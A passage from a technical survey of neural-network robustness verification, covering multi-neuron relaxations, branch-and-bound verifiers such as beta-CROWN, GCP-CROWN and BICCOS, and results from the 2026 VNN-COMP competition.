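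Suppose a neuron adds up 100 inputs that each range from $-1$ to 1. If half are 1 and half are $-1$, the sum is zero and so is the neuron's output. The triangle over $[-100, 100]$ allows an output of up to 50 at this point. The joint relaxation allows only 0, because the point is a corner of the input box and so isn't an average of other points in the box. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues prove that the gap between the two relaxations can grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

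In the hand-worked network, $a_3 = \max(0, a_1 - a_2)$, and both inputs range from 0 to 3. The joint relaxation adds two upper limits,

$$a_3 \le a_1, \qquad a_3 \le 3 - a_2.$$

With $a_3 \le a_1$, the margin $a_1 + a_2 - a_3 + 1.9$ is at least $a_2 + 1.9$, which is at least 1.9 because $a_2$ is never negative. This raises the lower bound from 0.775 to 1.9, the exact minimum.

A neuron with 100 inputs can have about $5 \times 10^{30}$ such inequalities. But an algorithm can find the one that a candidate solution violates most in time proportional to the number of inputs, so a verifier only has to generate the few it needs. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues used this algorithm to build two verifiers, OptC2V and FastC2V. OptC2V adds violated inequalities to the linear program. FastC2V runs back-substitution with CROWN's lines and works out which hidden values produced the resulting bound. It then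 replaces the upper line of any neuron where these values violate an inequality, and runs the back-substitution again.

The table shows how many of the first 1,000 test images each method verified at a fixed $\ell_\infty$ radius. "6 × 100" means six layers of 100 neurons. The last column counts the images for which an attack found no adversarial example, so no sound method could verify more. The figures for kPoly, a verifier that relaxes groups of neurons jointly, come from its own paper.

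| Network | DeepPoly | FastC2V | Linear program | OptC2V | kPoly | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6 × 100 | 160 | 279 | 201 | 429 | 441 | 842 |
| MNIST 9 × 200 | 259 | 392 | 307 | 528 | 506 | 911 |
| MNIST convolutional, ordinary training | 162 | 274 | 242 | 436 | 347 | 746 |
| MNIST convolutional, trained to be certifiable | 652 | 691 | 743 | 771 | 736 | 831 |
| CIFAR-10 convolutional, adversarial training | 359 | 390 | 373 | 398 | 399 | 482 |

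FastC2V verified more images than the linear program on six of the seven networks tested, and on the 9 × 200 network it took 57 seconds per image, compared with 47 minutes for the linear program. Yet it uses only one upper and one lower linear function per neuron, as CROWN does. The limit therefore comes from requiring both functions to depend on $z$ alone, not from having only two of them. On the networks with ordinary training, even OptC2V verified only 47% to 67% of the images that the attack couldn't break.

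### Relaxing several neurons together

Relations between neurons in the same layer are another source of information. Let one neuron compute $a_1 = \max(0, z)$ and another $a_2 = \max(0, -z)$, with $z$ between $-1$ and $1$. Their difference $a_1 - a_2$ always equals $z$, but separate triangles don't imply this. At $z = 0$, they allow $a_1 = 0.5$ and $a_2 = 0$. Relaxing each neuron over all its inputs doesn't help, since each has only the one input $z$. A multi-neuron relaxation can include the equation $a_1 - a_2 = z$ directly, because its constraints can involve both outputs.

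But finding such constraints for a whole network takes a lot of computation. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* proposes computing them for only a few neurons and using ordinary lines for the rest. It selects these neurons with the rules that branch-and-bound verifiers use to decide which neuron to split, since both tasks require finding neurons whose lines are especially loose. On fully connected MNIST networks, this let Marabou, an established verifier, solve 49% more queries in 17% less time.

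Semidefinite relaxations capture interactions within a layer in a different way. One can write $a = \max(0, z)$ without a case distinction, as

$$a \ge 0, \qquad a \ge z, \qquad a(a - z) = 0.$$

The last condition contains products of variables. A semidefinite relaxation replaces each product with a new variable, arranges these variables in a matrix, and requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, as any matrix of actual products is. The matrix includes products of different neurons' values, so the relaxation can capture how those neurons vary together. According to *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, neither this relaxation nor the triangle is always tighter. The triangle can be tighter when a layer has only one neuron, and the semidefinite relaxation is tighter on other examples. In 2019 it was also unclear how to extend the semidefinite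 relaxation beyond ReLU.

Case splitting passes the limit too, since a neuron that is known to be on or off needs no relaxation.

### Joint relaxations have a limit of their own

A multi-neuron relaxation can always include more neurons, so experiments can't settle whether enough of them would make the bounds exact. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, prove that they would not. They consider the tightest relaxation possible for one layer at a time, which takes the smallest convex region containing the joint behaviour of all its neurons. Their counterexample has two inputs between $-1$ and 1 and computes

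$$a_1 = \max(0, -x_1 - 1.5x_2 - 0.5), \qquad a_2 = \max(0, -x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 0.5),$$

$$f = |a_1 - 1| + |a_2 - 1|.$$

Further ReLUs compute the absolute values. The true minimum of $f$ is 1. If either $a_1$ or $a_2$ is zero, its term alone contributes 1. If both are positive, their sum is $-2x_1 - 1$, which is at most 1, so $f = 2 - (a_1 + a_2) \ge 1$. But the network can produce both $(a_1, a_2) = (2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, and any convex region that contains these two points also contains their midpoint $(1, 1)$, where $f$ would be 0. Constraints on later layers can't remove this point, so no relaxation that works layer by layer gives a lower bound above 0.

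Mao and colleagues show that the error can be arbitrarily large, but scaling up the output weights is enough to do this, since multiplying them by 1,000 also multiplies the error by 1,000. More significantly, the incompleteness remains even when the relaxation covers any fixed number of consecutive layers jointly, and it extends to sigmoid and tanh networks.

They also found that multi-neuron relaxations have an advantage over single-neuron ones. Any ReLU network can be rewritten, with a polynomial number of extra neurons, as an equivalent network for which a layer-by-layer multi-neuron relaxation is exact. Under the triangle relaxation, no ReLU network that computes even the larger of two numbers has exact bounds. For example, $\max(x, y) = y + \max(0, x - y)$. When $x$ and $y$ are between 0 and 1, the triangle gives an upper bound of 1.5, while the joint constraint that the ReLU's output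 is at most $1 - y$ gives the correct value of 1. Splitting the input region into convex pieces can also make the bounds exact, and multi-neuron relaxations need fewer pieces than triangles do. Exact verification is still hard in general, because the difficulty moves to finding the extra neurons and relaxing whole layers jointly.

### A limit for every fast method

Weng and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the minimum $\ell_1$ distortion within a factor of about $\ln n$ unless P = NP. This hardness theorem doesn't depend on any particular relaxation, so it also applies to joint and semidefinite relaxations that run in polynomial time.

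The set cover argument behind it is simple when every input is 0 or 1. Real-valued inputs need a safeguard, because a network might otherwise accept many half-chosen sets. For a problem with $d$ sets, the construction passes each input $x_i$ through

$$t_i = \max\left(0,\, x_i - 1 + \tfrac1d\right) - \max\left(0,\, \tfrac1d - x_i\right),$$

which is positive only if $x_i$ exceeds $1 - 1/d$. For each element, the network takes the largest $t_i$ among the sets that contain it, and the output is the smallest of these values over all the elements. At the all-zero input, the output is $-1/d$. It becomes positive only when every element belongs to a set whose input exceeds $1 - 1/d$. If the smallest cover has $k$ sets, the minimum $\ell_1$ distortion is therefore $k(1 - 1/d)$. With the elements 1, 2, 3 and the sets $\{1,2\}$, $\{2,3\}$ and $\{1,3\}$, two sets are necessary and the distortion is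 $4/3$. Approximating the distance is therefore as hard as approximating $k$.

Weng and colleagues show that under a stronger assumption, that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case, any algorithm that achieves the factor must take at least roughly $2^{n^c}$ time for some constant $c$ above zero. This also rules out some algorithms that take longer than polynomial time.

The theorem is narrower than its wording may suggest. In the construction for real inputs, $n$ is the number of elements to cover, and the network needs more ReLUs than that to compute the maxima and minima. Counting neurons instead changes the constant in front of the logarithm but keeps the growth logarithmic. The statement is also asymptotic, so setting $n = 1{,}000$ doesn't show that a factor of 7 is unavoidable for a network of that size. And the proof doesn't carry over to $\ell_\infty$, where raising all the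 inputs together takes a perturbation of size $1 - 1/d$ however many sets the cover needs.

The worst case also doesn't determine how hard a trained network is to verify. In the exact-solver experiment, the solver ran out of time on many images when the network had ordinary or adversarial training, but it settled every image within the hour when a network of the same size was trained to be certifiable.

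## How did later verifiers tighten the bounds?

Later verifiers kept back-substitution but stopped relying on a single pass with fixed lines. They tune the slopes of these lines by gradient ascent, split unstable neurons into on and off cases, and add linear constraints to the backward pass. On CNN-B-Adv, a convolutional CIFAR-10 network that recurs in their experiments, plain CROWN verifies 21.5% of the test images at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 2/255, and the best later methods verify just over half. No method could verify more than 65%, because the network misclassifies the remaining images or an attack succeeds on them. Newer verifiers have surpassed the pre-2025 results below.

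### Tuning the slopes

CROWN's area rule sets each lower slope without regard to the margin. alpha-CROWN, which *Fast and Complete* introduced in 2020, treats each lower slope as a variable $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and searches for the values that give the highest margin bound. The algorithm computes the bound from a starting set of slopes and uses automatic differentiation to find the bound's gradient with respect to the slopes. It then adjusts the slopes along the gradient to raise the bound, clips any that leave the range to 0 or 1, and repeats.

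Take the two margins on which CROWN's rule and Fast-Lin's gave opposite results, $g_1 = \max(0, x + 0.2) + 0.5$ and $g_2 = \max(0, x + 0.2) - x$, with $x$ between $-1$ and 1. As functions of the slope, their lower bounds are

$$g_1 \ge 0.5 - 0.8\alpha, \qquad g_2 \ge 1.2\alpha - 1.$$

Gradient ascent lowers the slope to 0 for $g_1$ and raises it to 1 for $g_2$. The bounds become 0.5 and 0.2, which are the true minima.

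Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time, even if gradient ascent hasn't found the best slopes. It may never find them, because the problem is non-convex once the slopes also affect the hidden layers' ranges.

Each bounded quantity needs its own slopes, as in the network worked by hand, because different quantities reach their worst values at different inputs. But a large network has too many hidden neurons to tune separate slopes for each. With ten hidden layers of 1,000 unstable neurons each, the lower bounds on the hidden neurons alone would need 45 million slopes. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) therefore shares one set among all the neurons in a layer, which reduces this number to 45,000.

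Tuning the hidden layers' slopes can give a better bound than a linear program whose inner bounds are fixed. The program needs $l$ and $u$ to be constants, because the upper side of the triangle, $a \le u(z - l)/(u - l)$, is not linear if they vary. In back-substitution, $l$ and $u$ are functions of earlier slopes, so gradient steps on the margin bound can also narrow the inner ranges. In the hand-worked network, CROWN's range for $z_3$ in the ball of size 1 around $(1, 0)$ is $[-2.5, 2.5]$. A linear program that uses this range gives a margin bound of 0.65. Tuning the slopes narrows the range to $[-2.25, 2.25]$ and raises the margin bound to 0.775. Linear programming would also reach 0.775 if it were used to compute every inner range, so alpha-CROWN remains subject to the triangle's limit.

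### Splitting neurons into cases

Branch and bound overcomes that limit by removing relaxations one at a time. The verifier picks an unstable neuron and divides the ball into the inputs that switch it on and those that switch it off. The neuron is linear within each part, so it needs no relaxation there. If the margin bound is positive in both parts, the whole ball is safe. If either part remains undecided, the verifier splits another neuron there.

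In the hand-worked network, CROWN's bound for the ball around $(1, 0)$ was $-0.35$. Splitting on the sign of $z_3$, and using a flat lower line for $a_2$ in one of the two cases, raises it to $1.9$, the exact minimum. If $z_3$ is negative, then $a_3 = 0$ and the margin is $a_1 + a_2 + 1.9$, which CROWN's lines bound below by $2x_1 + 1.9 \ge 1.9$. If $z_3$ is zero or more, then $a_3 = a_1 - a_2$ and the margin is $2a_2 + 1.9$, which the flat line $a_2 \ge 0$ bounds below by $1.9$.

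The lowest bound among the current cases is a valid bound for the whole ball, so a user can stop the search early and still have a sound result. The number of cases may double with every split, so it matters which neuron is split. Wang and colleagues used two existing rules to choose it. BaBSR quickly estimates how much splitting each neuron would raise the bound. Filtered smart branching computes bounds for BaBSR's best few candidates before choosing one.

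For networks with few inputs, such as controllers, a verifier can divide the input box instead. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* describes halving either the longest side or the side whose width times its absolute coefficient in the linear bound is largest. The verifier usually starts with an attack. If the attack finds no counterexample, the verifier runs one round of bound propagation, and it starts splitting only if that round is inconclusive.

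Earlier branch-and-bound verifiers typically solved a linear program for each case. *Fast and Complete* used alpha-CROWN instead and bounded hundreds of cases at once on a graphics processor. Each test on a CIFAR-10 network called Deep checked whether changing an image, within a radius set for that image, could make a given wrong class outscore the correct one. The average time per test fell from 2,855 seconds with BaBSR and linear programming to 82 seconds, and the share of tests that timed out after an hour fell from 54% to 1.6%.

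But back-substitution as described so far ignores part of what a split establishes. In the earlier case where $z_3 \ge 0$, the margin is $2a_2 + 1.9$. If we keep CROWN's lower line of slope 1, the bound is the minimum of $2z_2 + 1.9$, which is $-0.1$, so the verifier splits $z_2$ as well. In the half where $z_2 \ge 0$, the margin is exactly $2z_2 + 1.9$, so it is at least 1.9. But the last step of back-substitution minimises $2(x_1 - x_2) + 1.9$ over the entire ball, including the point $(0, 1)$, where $z_2 = -1$, so the result is again $-0.1$. No relaxation remains in this case, so further splitting can't improve the bound.

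*Fast and Complete* proves that branch and bound with such bounds is incomplete for this reason. The same flaw can make a verifier keep working on a case that contains no inputs because two splits contradict each other. When the search gets stuck, the paper's method calls a linear programming solver, which can enforce the split conditions.

### Enforcing the splits with a multiplier

beta-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, puts the split conditions into back-substitution itself. Suppose that the backward pass has reached layer $k$ and the bound on the margin is $\underline{A}^{(k)} z^{(k)} + C$, where $C$ is a constant. Suppose also that the current case requires $z_r \ge 0$ for some neuron $r$ in this layer. Then for any number $\beta \ge 0$,

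$$\min_{\substack{x \in B \\ z_r \ge 0}} \left(\underline{A}^{(k)} z^{(k)} + C\right) \;\ge\; \min_{\substack{x \in B \\ z_r \ge 0}} \left(\underline{A}^{(k)} z^{(k)} + C - \beta z_r\right)$$

$$\ge\; \min_{x \in B} \left(\underline{A}^{(k)} z^{(k)} + C - \beta z_r\right).$$

The first inequality holds because $\beta z_r$ is never negative in this case, so subtracting it can't raise the minimum. The second holds because dropping the condition $z_r \ge 0$ only enlarges the set of inputs being minimised over. The last expression no longer has a condition on $z_r$, so back-substitution can handle it as usual.

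In the algorithm, this means lowering the coefficient of $z_r$ by $\beta$. If the case requires $z_r < 0$, the same argument allows raising the coefficient by $\beta$. With one multiplier for each split neuron in the row $\beta^{(k)}$, the step to the previous layer becomes

$$v^{(k-1)} = \left(\underline{A}^{(k)} + \beta^{(k)} S^{(k)}\right) W^{(k)},$$

where the diagonal matrix $S^{(k)}$ has $-1$ for neurons split on, $+1$ for neurons split off, and 0 for the rest. The biases of layer $k$ use the changed coefficients too. Setting every $\beta$ to zero gives back CROWN's bound for the case.

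In the stuck case above, the expression becomes $(2 - \beta) z_2 + 1.9$, with $z_2$ between $-1$ and 3 over the whole ball. Its minimum is $-0.1 + \beta$ for $\beta$ up to 2 and falls for larger $\beta$. The best multiplier is $\beta = 2$, which gives the exact bound of 1.9.

The multipliers also let the verifier detect empty cases, in which no input satisfies all the splits. Suppose $x$ lies between 0 and 1 and the splits require both $x - 0.7 \ge 0$ and $x - 0.3 < 0$. If both constraints use the same multiplier $\beta$, the added terms are $-\beta(x - 0.7) + \beta(x - 0.3) = 0.4\beta$. The bound grows without limit as $\beta$ rises, so it eventually becomes positive and the verifier can close the case. Wang and colleagues prove that branch and bound with these multipliers is complete.

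They also prove that, for fixed inner bounds, the best values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ give the same result as the linear program with the split conditions. The verifier therefore no longer needs to solve a separate linear program for each case. It tunes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ together by gradient ascent, and it can stop before the search converges because any $\beta$ of zero or more gives a sound bound. The computation is almost entirely matrix products. All cases share the same weights and differ only in their ranges, slopes and multipliers, so a graphics processor can bound many of them together.

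In 2021, beta-CROWN verified 46.5% of 200 test images on the CNN-B-Adv network at radius 2/255, taking an average of 32 seconds per image. CROWN verified 21.5% in half a second per image, and a semidefinite relaxation method verified 32.8% but took more than 25 hours per image. Beta-CROWN improved most on CROWN on an MNIST network, CNN-A-Adv, at radius 0.3. CROWN verified 1% of the images in 0.1 seconds per image, while beta-CROWN verified 70.5% in 21 seconds per image. The upper limit on the percentage that could be verified was 76.5%. Both networks were adversarially trained.

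Splitting also did better than the joint relaxation of each neuron over all its inputs. On an MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons, beta-CROWN verified 69.9% of 1,000 images, compared with 42.9% for OptC2V. But the improvement didn't come from splitting alone, because on this small network Wang and colleagues spent most of the time limit computing some of the inner bounds with an exact solver.

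### Adding constraints between neurons

Splitting removes the slack of one neuron at a time, but some slack comes from combinations of values that no input produces. To rule these out, one can add cutting planes, or cuts, a standard tool of integer programming. Give each unstable neuron a switch $\delta$ that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. The constraints

$$a \ge 0, \qquad a \ge z, \qquad a \le u\delta, \qquad a \le z - l(1 - \delta)$$

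then describe the ReLU exactly. If $\delta$ may take any value between 0 and 1, they describe the triangle. A cut is a further linear inequality that holds for every true on/off setting but excludes some of the fractional ones.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, showed how to use cuts in back-substitution. Their method, GCP-CROWN, accepts any linear inequality on the values $z$, $a$ and $\delta$ of any layers. It rewrites the inequality as an expression that is never positive and adds $\beta \ge 0$ times this expression to the margin. The backward pass includes the cut's terms for each layer when it reaches that layer. The split conditions of beta-CROWN are a special case of these cuts. The inequality $a_3 \le a_1$, which made the bound exact in the hand-worked network, is a cut that spans two layers. Adding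 $a_3 - a_1$ to the margin (with $\beta = 1$) gives the same bound of 1.9 without a linear program or any splitting.

To find cuts, Zhang and colleagues run a commercial integer programming solver with its branching turned off. They had noticed that the cuts such solvers generate sometimes let them settle hard cases with very little branching. The solver runs on the CPU while the GPU runs branch and bound, adding new cuts as they arrive. The verifier takes the easiest cases first, leaving the hard ones until stronger cuts are available.

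The effect is clear in 100 tests on Base, a CIFAR-10 network. The tests were of the same kind as those for Deep, and each had a one-hour limit. The averages count a test that ran out of time as 3,600 seconds.

| Verifier | Average time | Average number of branches | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR with linear programming | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| Fast and Complete | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% |
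| beta-CROWN | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |
| GCP-CROWN | 4 s | 2,581 | 0% |

The middle two verifiers were faster because they bounded far more branches per second. GCP-CROWN needed about 80 times fewer branches than beta-CROWN. On CNN-B-Adv, the share of images verified rose only slightly in 2022, from 46.5% to 48.5%, and the average time rose to 58 seconds.

The integer programming solver becomes the bottleneck on large networks, where it may not produce any cuts before time runs out. BICCOS, the method of Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, gets its cuts from the search instead. Suppose that the verifier has proved the margin positive in the case where neurons 1 and 3 are both off. Any adversarial example must then have at least one of them on, so

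$$\delta_1 + \delta_3 \ge 1.$$

Safe inputs may violate this inequality, but the verifier has already checked them, so the remaining search can exclude them.

This cut is of little use in the search tree that produced it. If the first split was on neuron 1, every case on the other side already has $\delta_1 = 1$ and satisfies the inequality. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten the cut by dropping the splits that contributed least to the proof and checking whether the bound stays positive without them. If turning off neuron 3 is enough by itself, the cut becomes $\delta_3 \ge 1$, and the verifier can treat neuron 3 as on everywhere else. BICCOS also grows several shallow trees with different first splits before the main search, because a cut from one tree can help in another.

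On CNN-B-Adv, BICCOS, the verifier by Zhou and colleagues, verified 54.5% of the images in 18 seconds on average. On the same hardware, GCP-CROWN verified 49% in 10 seconds and beta-CROWN 47.5% in 6 seconds. BICCOS reached 54.5% in a configuration that could also add the solver's cuts, and the basic version without them verified 52%. On a set of larger CIFAR-100 networks, BICCOS verified 125 properties, while beta-CROWN and GCP-CROWN each verified 119. At most 168 properties could be verified, because the attack had found counterexamples to the others.

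### Splitting curved activations

Splitting a ReLU at zero makes it linear on both sides, but a sigmoid stays curved wherever it is split. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GenBaB for such functions, which has to choose the splitting point as well as the neuron. The midpoint of the range is often a poor choice. Even for a ReLU whose input ranges from $-1$ to 3, splitting at the midpoint, 1, would leave the lower part unstable, whereas splitting at 0 removes all the slack. GenBaB looks for the point $p$ that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower lines on $[l, p]$ and $[p, u]$. It solves this problem in advance for a grid of ranges and stores the answers in a table, so during verification it only looks up the nearest range. To choose the neuron, it estimates the new margin bound from linear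 bounds it has already computed. The split then enters back-substitution through a multiplier, as in beta-CROWN.

The same scheme covers products of two neurons, which occur in transformers. If a value feeds into several nonlinear operations, GenBaB adds up their areas when choosing where to split it. The gain was largest for strongly curved functions. On a network with four layers of 100 neurons and sine activations, the share of verified instances rose from 4% to 60%. Unlike a ReLU network, such a network doesn't become linear after a finite number of splits, so a little slack remains in every case.

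### Shrinking the input region

After each split, beta-CROWN could recompute the ranges of all hidden neurons, but this takes too long in practice. *Clip-and-Verify* (December 2025) gives an example with three hidden layers in which it takes about 10 seconds per case, and notes that existing implementations therefore compute these ranges once, at the start, and reuse them. The splits then improve the margin bound but leave the hidden neurons' ranges as wide as they were for the whole ball.

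Clip-and-Verify narrows these ranges using linear functions that the verifier already has. When it first bounded a neuron $z_r$, back-substitution produced a linear function of the input that lies above $z_r$ and another that lies below it. If a case requires $z_r \ge 0$, the upper function must be zero or more at every input in that case. This is a linear condition on the input, which one can write as $g \cdot x + h \le 0$. The quicker version, relaxed clipping, cuts the input box down to the smallest box that contains all the points satisfying the condition. For each coordinate with $g_i > 0$, the new upper limit is

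$$x_i \;\le\; \frac{1}{g_i}\left(-h - \sum_{j \ne i} \min_{x_j}\, g_j x_j\right),$$

unless the old limit was already lower. Coordinates with $g_i < 0$ get a new lower limit in the same way. The verifier then evaluates the stored linear functions over the smaller box, which takes about 0.3 seconds in the same example.

In the hand-worked network, the ball around $(1, 0)$ is the box with $x_1$ between 0 and 2 and $x_2$ between $-1$ and 1. If $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ is at most zero, then $x_1$ is at most 1 because $x_2$ is at least $-1$, and $x_2$ is at most 0 because $x_1$ is at least 0. These limits shrink the box to a quarter of its area. Over this smaller box, $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$ ranges from 0 to 2 instead of from $-1$ to 3, so splitting on the neuron with input $z_1$ has also made the neuron with input $z_2$ stable in this case.

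The smaller box still contains points that violate the condition, such as $(1, 0)$. Complete clipping excludes these too. To bound a neuron whose stored lower function is $\alpha \cdot x + c$, it uses a multiplier once more and computes

$$\max_{\beta \ge 0}\; \min_{x \in \text{box}} \left(\alpha \cdot x + c + \beta\,(g \cdot x + h)\right).$$

The inner minimum is a concave, piecewise linear function of $\beta$, with breakpoints where one of the coefficients $\alpha_j + \beta g_j$ changes sign. The algorithm can find the exact maximum by sorting these breakpoints. With several conditions, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. Because complete clipping treats each neuron separately, the verifier may use it only on the neurons likely to matter most.

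Clipping also helps when the verifier splits the input box rather than the neurons. Even if the margin bound over a box is negative, the linear function that gives the bound may still be positive on part of the box. That part is already safe, so the verifier can cut it away before splitting the rest. On the control benchmark lsnc, complete clipping reduced the number of cases from 142 million to 5.3 million and the total time from 115 to 84 seconds. In a much harder test of whether a controller keeps a simulated drone stable, the verifier did not finish within three days without clipping, but took about 22 hours with complete clipping. On the benchmark nn4sys, however, complete clipping halved the number of cases but raised the total time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds.

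*Clip-and-Verify* compares the methods on the same hardware for networks where the verifier splits neurons. The table gives the percentage of instances verified, with the average time for those verified in brackets. The radius is 0.3 for the MNIST network and 2/255 for CNN-B-Adv. A dash means the comparison has no result for that method.

| Network or benchmark | beta-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | Clipping with beta-CROWN | Clipping with BICCOS | Upper limit |
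|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 71.0 (4.3 s) | 71.5 (6.6 s) | 76.0 (6.9 s) | 74.0 (3.3 s) | 76.0 (6.4 s) | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 47.0 (8.3 s) | 49.5 (12.2 s) | 51.0 (10.8 s) | 49.0 (7.5 s) | 51.5 (7.7 s) | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5 (8.2 s) | – | 60.5 (8.8 s) | 63.0 (6.6 s) | 65.5 (8.2 s) | 84.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 67.5 (8.7 s) | – | 69.0 (9.7 s) | 70.0 (9.5 s) | 72.0 (10.5 s) | 78.5 |
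| Vision transformer | 59.0 (22.0 s) | – | – | 61.0 (10.8 s) | – | 100.0 |

On CNN-B-Adv, BICCOS scores lower here than the 54.5% that Zhou and colleagues reported, possibly because their best configuration could also use the solver's cuts. On the MNIST network, the best methods are within one image of the upper limit. Adding clipping to BICCOS verified only one more of the 200 CNN-B-Adv images, and 27 were still neither verified nor successfully attacked.

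## Which networks can be certified this way today?

In 2026, verifiers built on back-substitution can certify many inputs to image classifiers with a few million parameters, some inputs to very small transformers, and most of the neural controllers in the standard benchmarks. They work best on networks trained to be easy to certify. They are still far from certifying large language models.

### Back-substitution on any architecture

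Fast-Lin and CROWN assume that a network is a chain of layers. auto_LiRPA, the software library that accompanied *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, removes this restriction. It represents the network as a computation graph, in which each node performs one elementary operation, such as a matrix product, an addition or a ReLU, on the outputs of its parent nodes. Each type of operation needs a rule that supplies one linear function below it and one above it, valid for given ranges of its inputs. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* sets out the backward pass for a lower bound:

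1. Give the output node the coefficient 1 and every other node the coefficient 0.
2. Pick a node that has received contributions from every node that uses its output. Multiply the positive part of its coefficient by the lower linear function and the negative part by the upper one.
3. Add the results to the coefficients of the node's parents, and add any constants to a running total.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the input still has a coefficient.

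The library can find the ranges that the rules require by running the same procedure on the part of the graph that ends at the node in question. On a plain chain of layers, the method reduces to CROWN.

Convolutions cause no loss of precision because they are linear, and the same goes for average pooling and for batch normalisation in a trained network. Skip connections, which carry a value past one or more layers and add it back later, need only an addition. But they do make the order of the steps important. Take a block that computes $h - \max(0, h)$, with $h$ between $-1$ and 3. The direct path gives $h$ the coefficient 1, and the path through the ReLU's upper line gives it $-0.75$. Adding the two yields

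$$h - \max(0, h) \;\ge\; 0.25h - 0.75 \;\ge\; -1,$$

which is exact, whereas interval arithmetic gives $-4$. If the algorithm moved on from $h$ after only the first contribution had arrived, it would miss this cancellation or leave part of the expression out. Luna, the verifier component by LeCates and Wu, therefore counts the outstanding contributions at each node. Where paths meet, it also attaches the constants to only one of them, so that it doesn't count them twice.

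### Why attention is harder

A transformer uses an operation called attention to mix information between tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image. For each pair of tokens, attention multiplies two vectors to get a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is a sum of other vectors multiplied by these weights. Attention therefore multiplies quantities that depend on the input by each other twice, once before the softmax and once after.

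The McCormick envelopes described earlier supply the linear bounds for a product. One of the two lower bounds is

$$xy \;\ge\; l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y,$$

and the error is exactly $(x - l_x)(y - l_y)$. At the far corner of the region this equals the width of $x$'s range times the width of $y$'s. Doubling both ranges therefore quadruples the largest error, while the gap of an unstable ReLU only doubles when $l$ and $u$ do. The rule also treats $x$ and $y$ as independent. If both are the same number between $-1$ and 1, their product is a square and can't be negative, but the best average of the two lower bounds is $-1$.

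For softmax, much depends on how one writes the formula. Suppose there are two scores, $s_1$ and $s_2$, each between $-1$ and 1. The first share is

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{s_2 - s_1}}.$$

Applying interval arithmetic to the left-hand form, one operation at a time, gives a range of about 0.07 to 3.69, although a share can never exceed 1. Because the right-hand form contains $s_1$ only once, it gives the exact range, 0.12 to 0.88. The two shares must add up to 1, but adding their separate ranges gives a sum between 0.24 and 1.76. Back-substitution with CROWN's lines for the sigmoid narrows this to between 0.945 and 1.055, since the slopes of the two shares cancel. The remaining slack can grow, as the network then multiplies the shares by other varying quantities and the next layer turns the result into new scores.

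### The 2026 competition

The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, gives a fairly broad picture of what the tools can do. Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on 24 benchmarks, containing 3,373 instances, in the main track of the 2026 edition. Each instance consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit. A tool settles an instance by proving the property or producing a counterexample.

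alpha,beta-CROWN, the verifier that combines the methods of the previous section, came first and settled 3,164 instances, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers, Wehbe and Bak, had an AI coding agent write it over two months, and it combines slope tuning in the style of alpha-CROWN with branch and bound on a graphics processor. PyRAT came third with 2,679. It describes the possible values in each layer by zonotopes, the kind of set on which DeepZ is also based.

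In the previous year's edition, alpha,beta-CROWN also came first and PyRAT third, with NeuralSAT second (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). That edition ranked seven tools and had 16 benchmarks in its main track. The benchmarks changed between the two years, so the totals aren't comparable, but in both years the best tools propagated linear bounds on graphics processors and split the undecided cases.

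The results of one entrant, SuperSimple, indicate how much the older methods can verify without splitting. It runs an attack, then CROWN, then CROWN with tuned slopes, and stops without an answer if none of these settles the instance. It proved 544 properties, compared with 1,982 for alpha,beta-CROWN. On a benchmark of malware classifiers it settled 149 of 150 instances, so splitting was hardly necessary there. It proved nothing on the CIFAR-100 networks, but the designers of that benchmark had removed the images that plain CROWN could verify.

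The table shows the results on the benchmarks with larger image networks and transformers, and on one made of networks trained to be certifiable.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Instances | Proved by alpha,beta-CROWN | Counterexamples it found | Left undecided | Settled by Vibecheck | Settled by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 | 158 | 119 |
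| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 | 178 | 110 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 15 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 | 111 | 70 |
| YOLO object detector | – | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 | 64 | 50 |
| Binarised traffic-sign networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 | 22 | 1 |
| Networks trained to be certifiable | – | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 | 33 | 16 |

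The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to certify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network here, yet alpha,beta-CROWN settled all of its instances. Some of those instances let only one pixel vary, however, while others let all 150,528 input values vary. When few inputs vary, most neurons' values change little and the neurons stay stable. The transformers have less than a thousandth as many parameters as VGG-16, but 77 of their 200 instances remained undecided at a radius of only 1/255.

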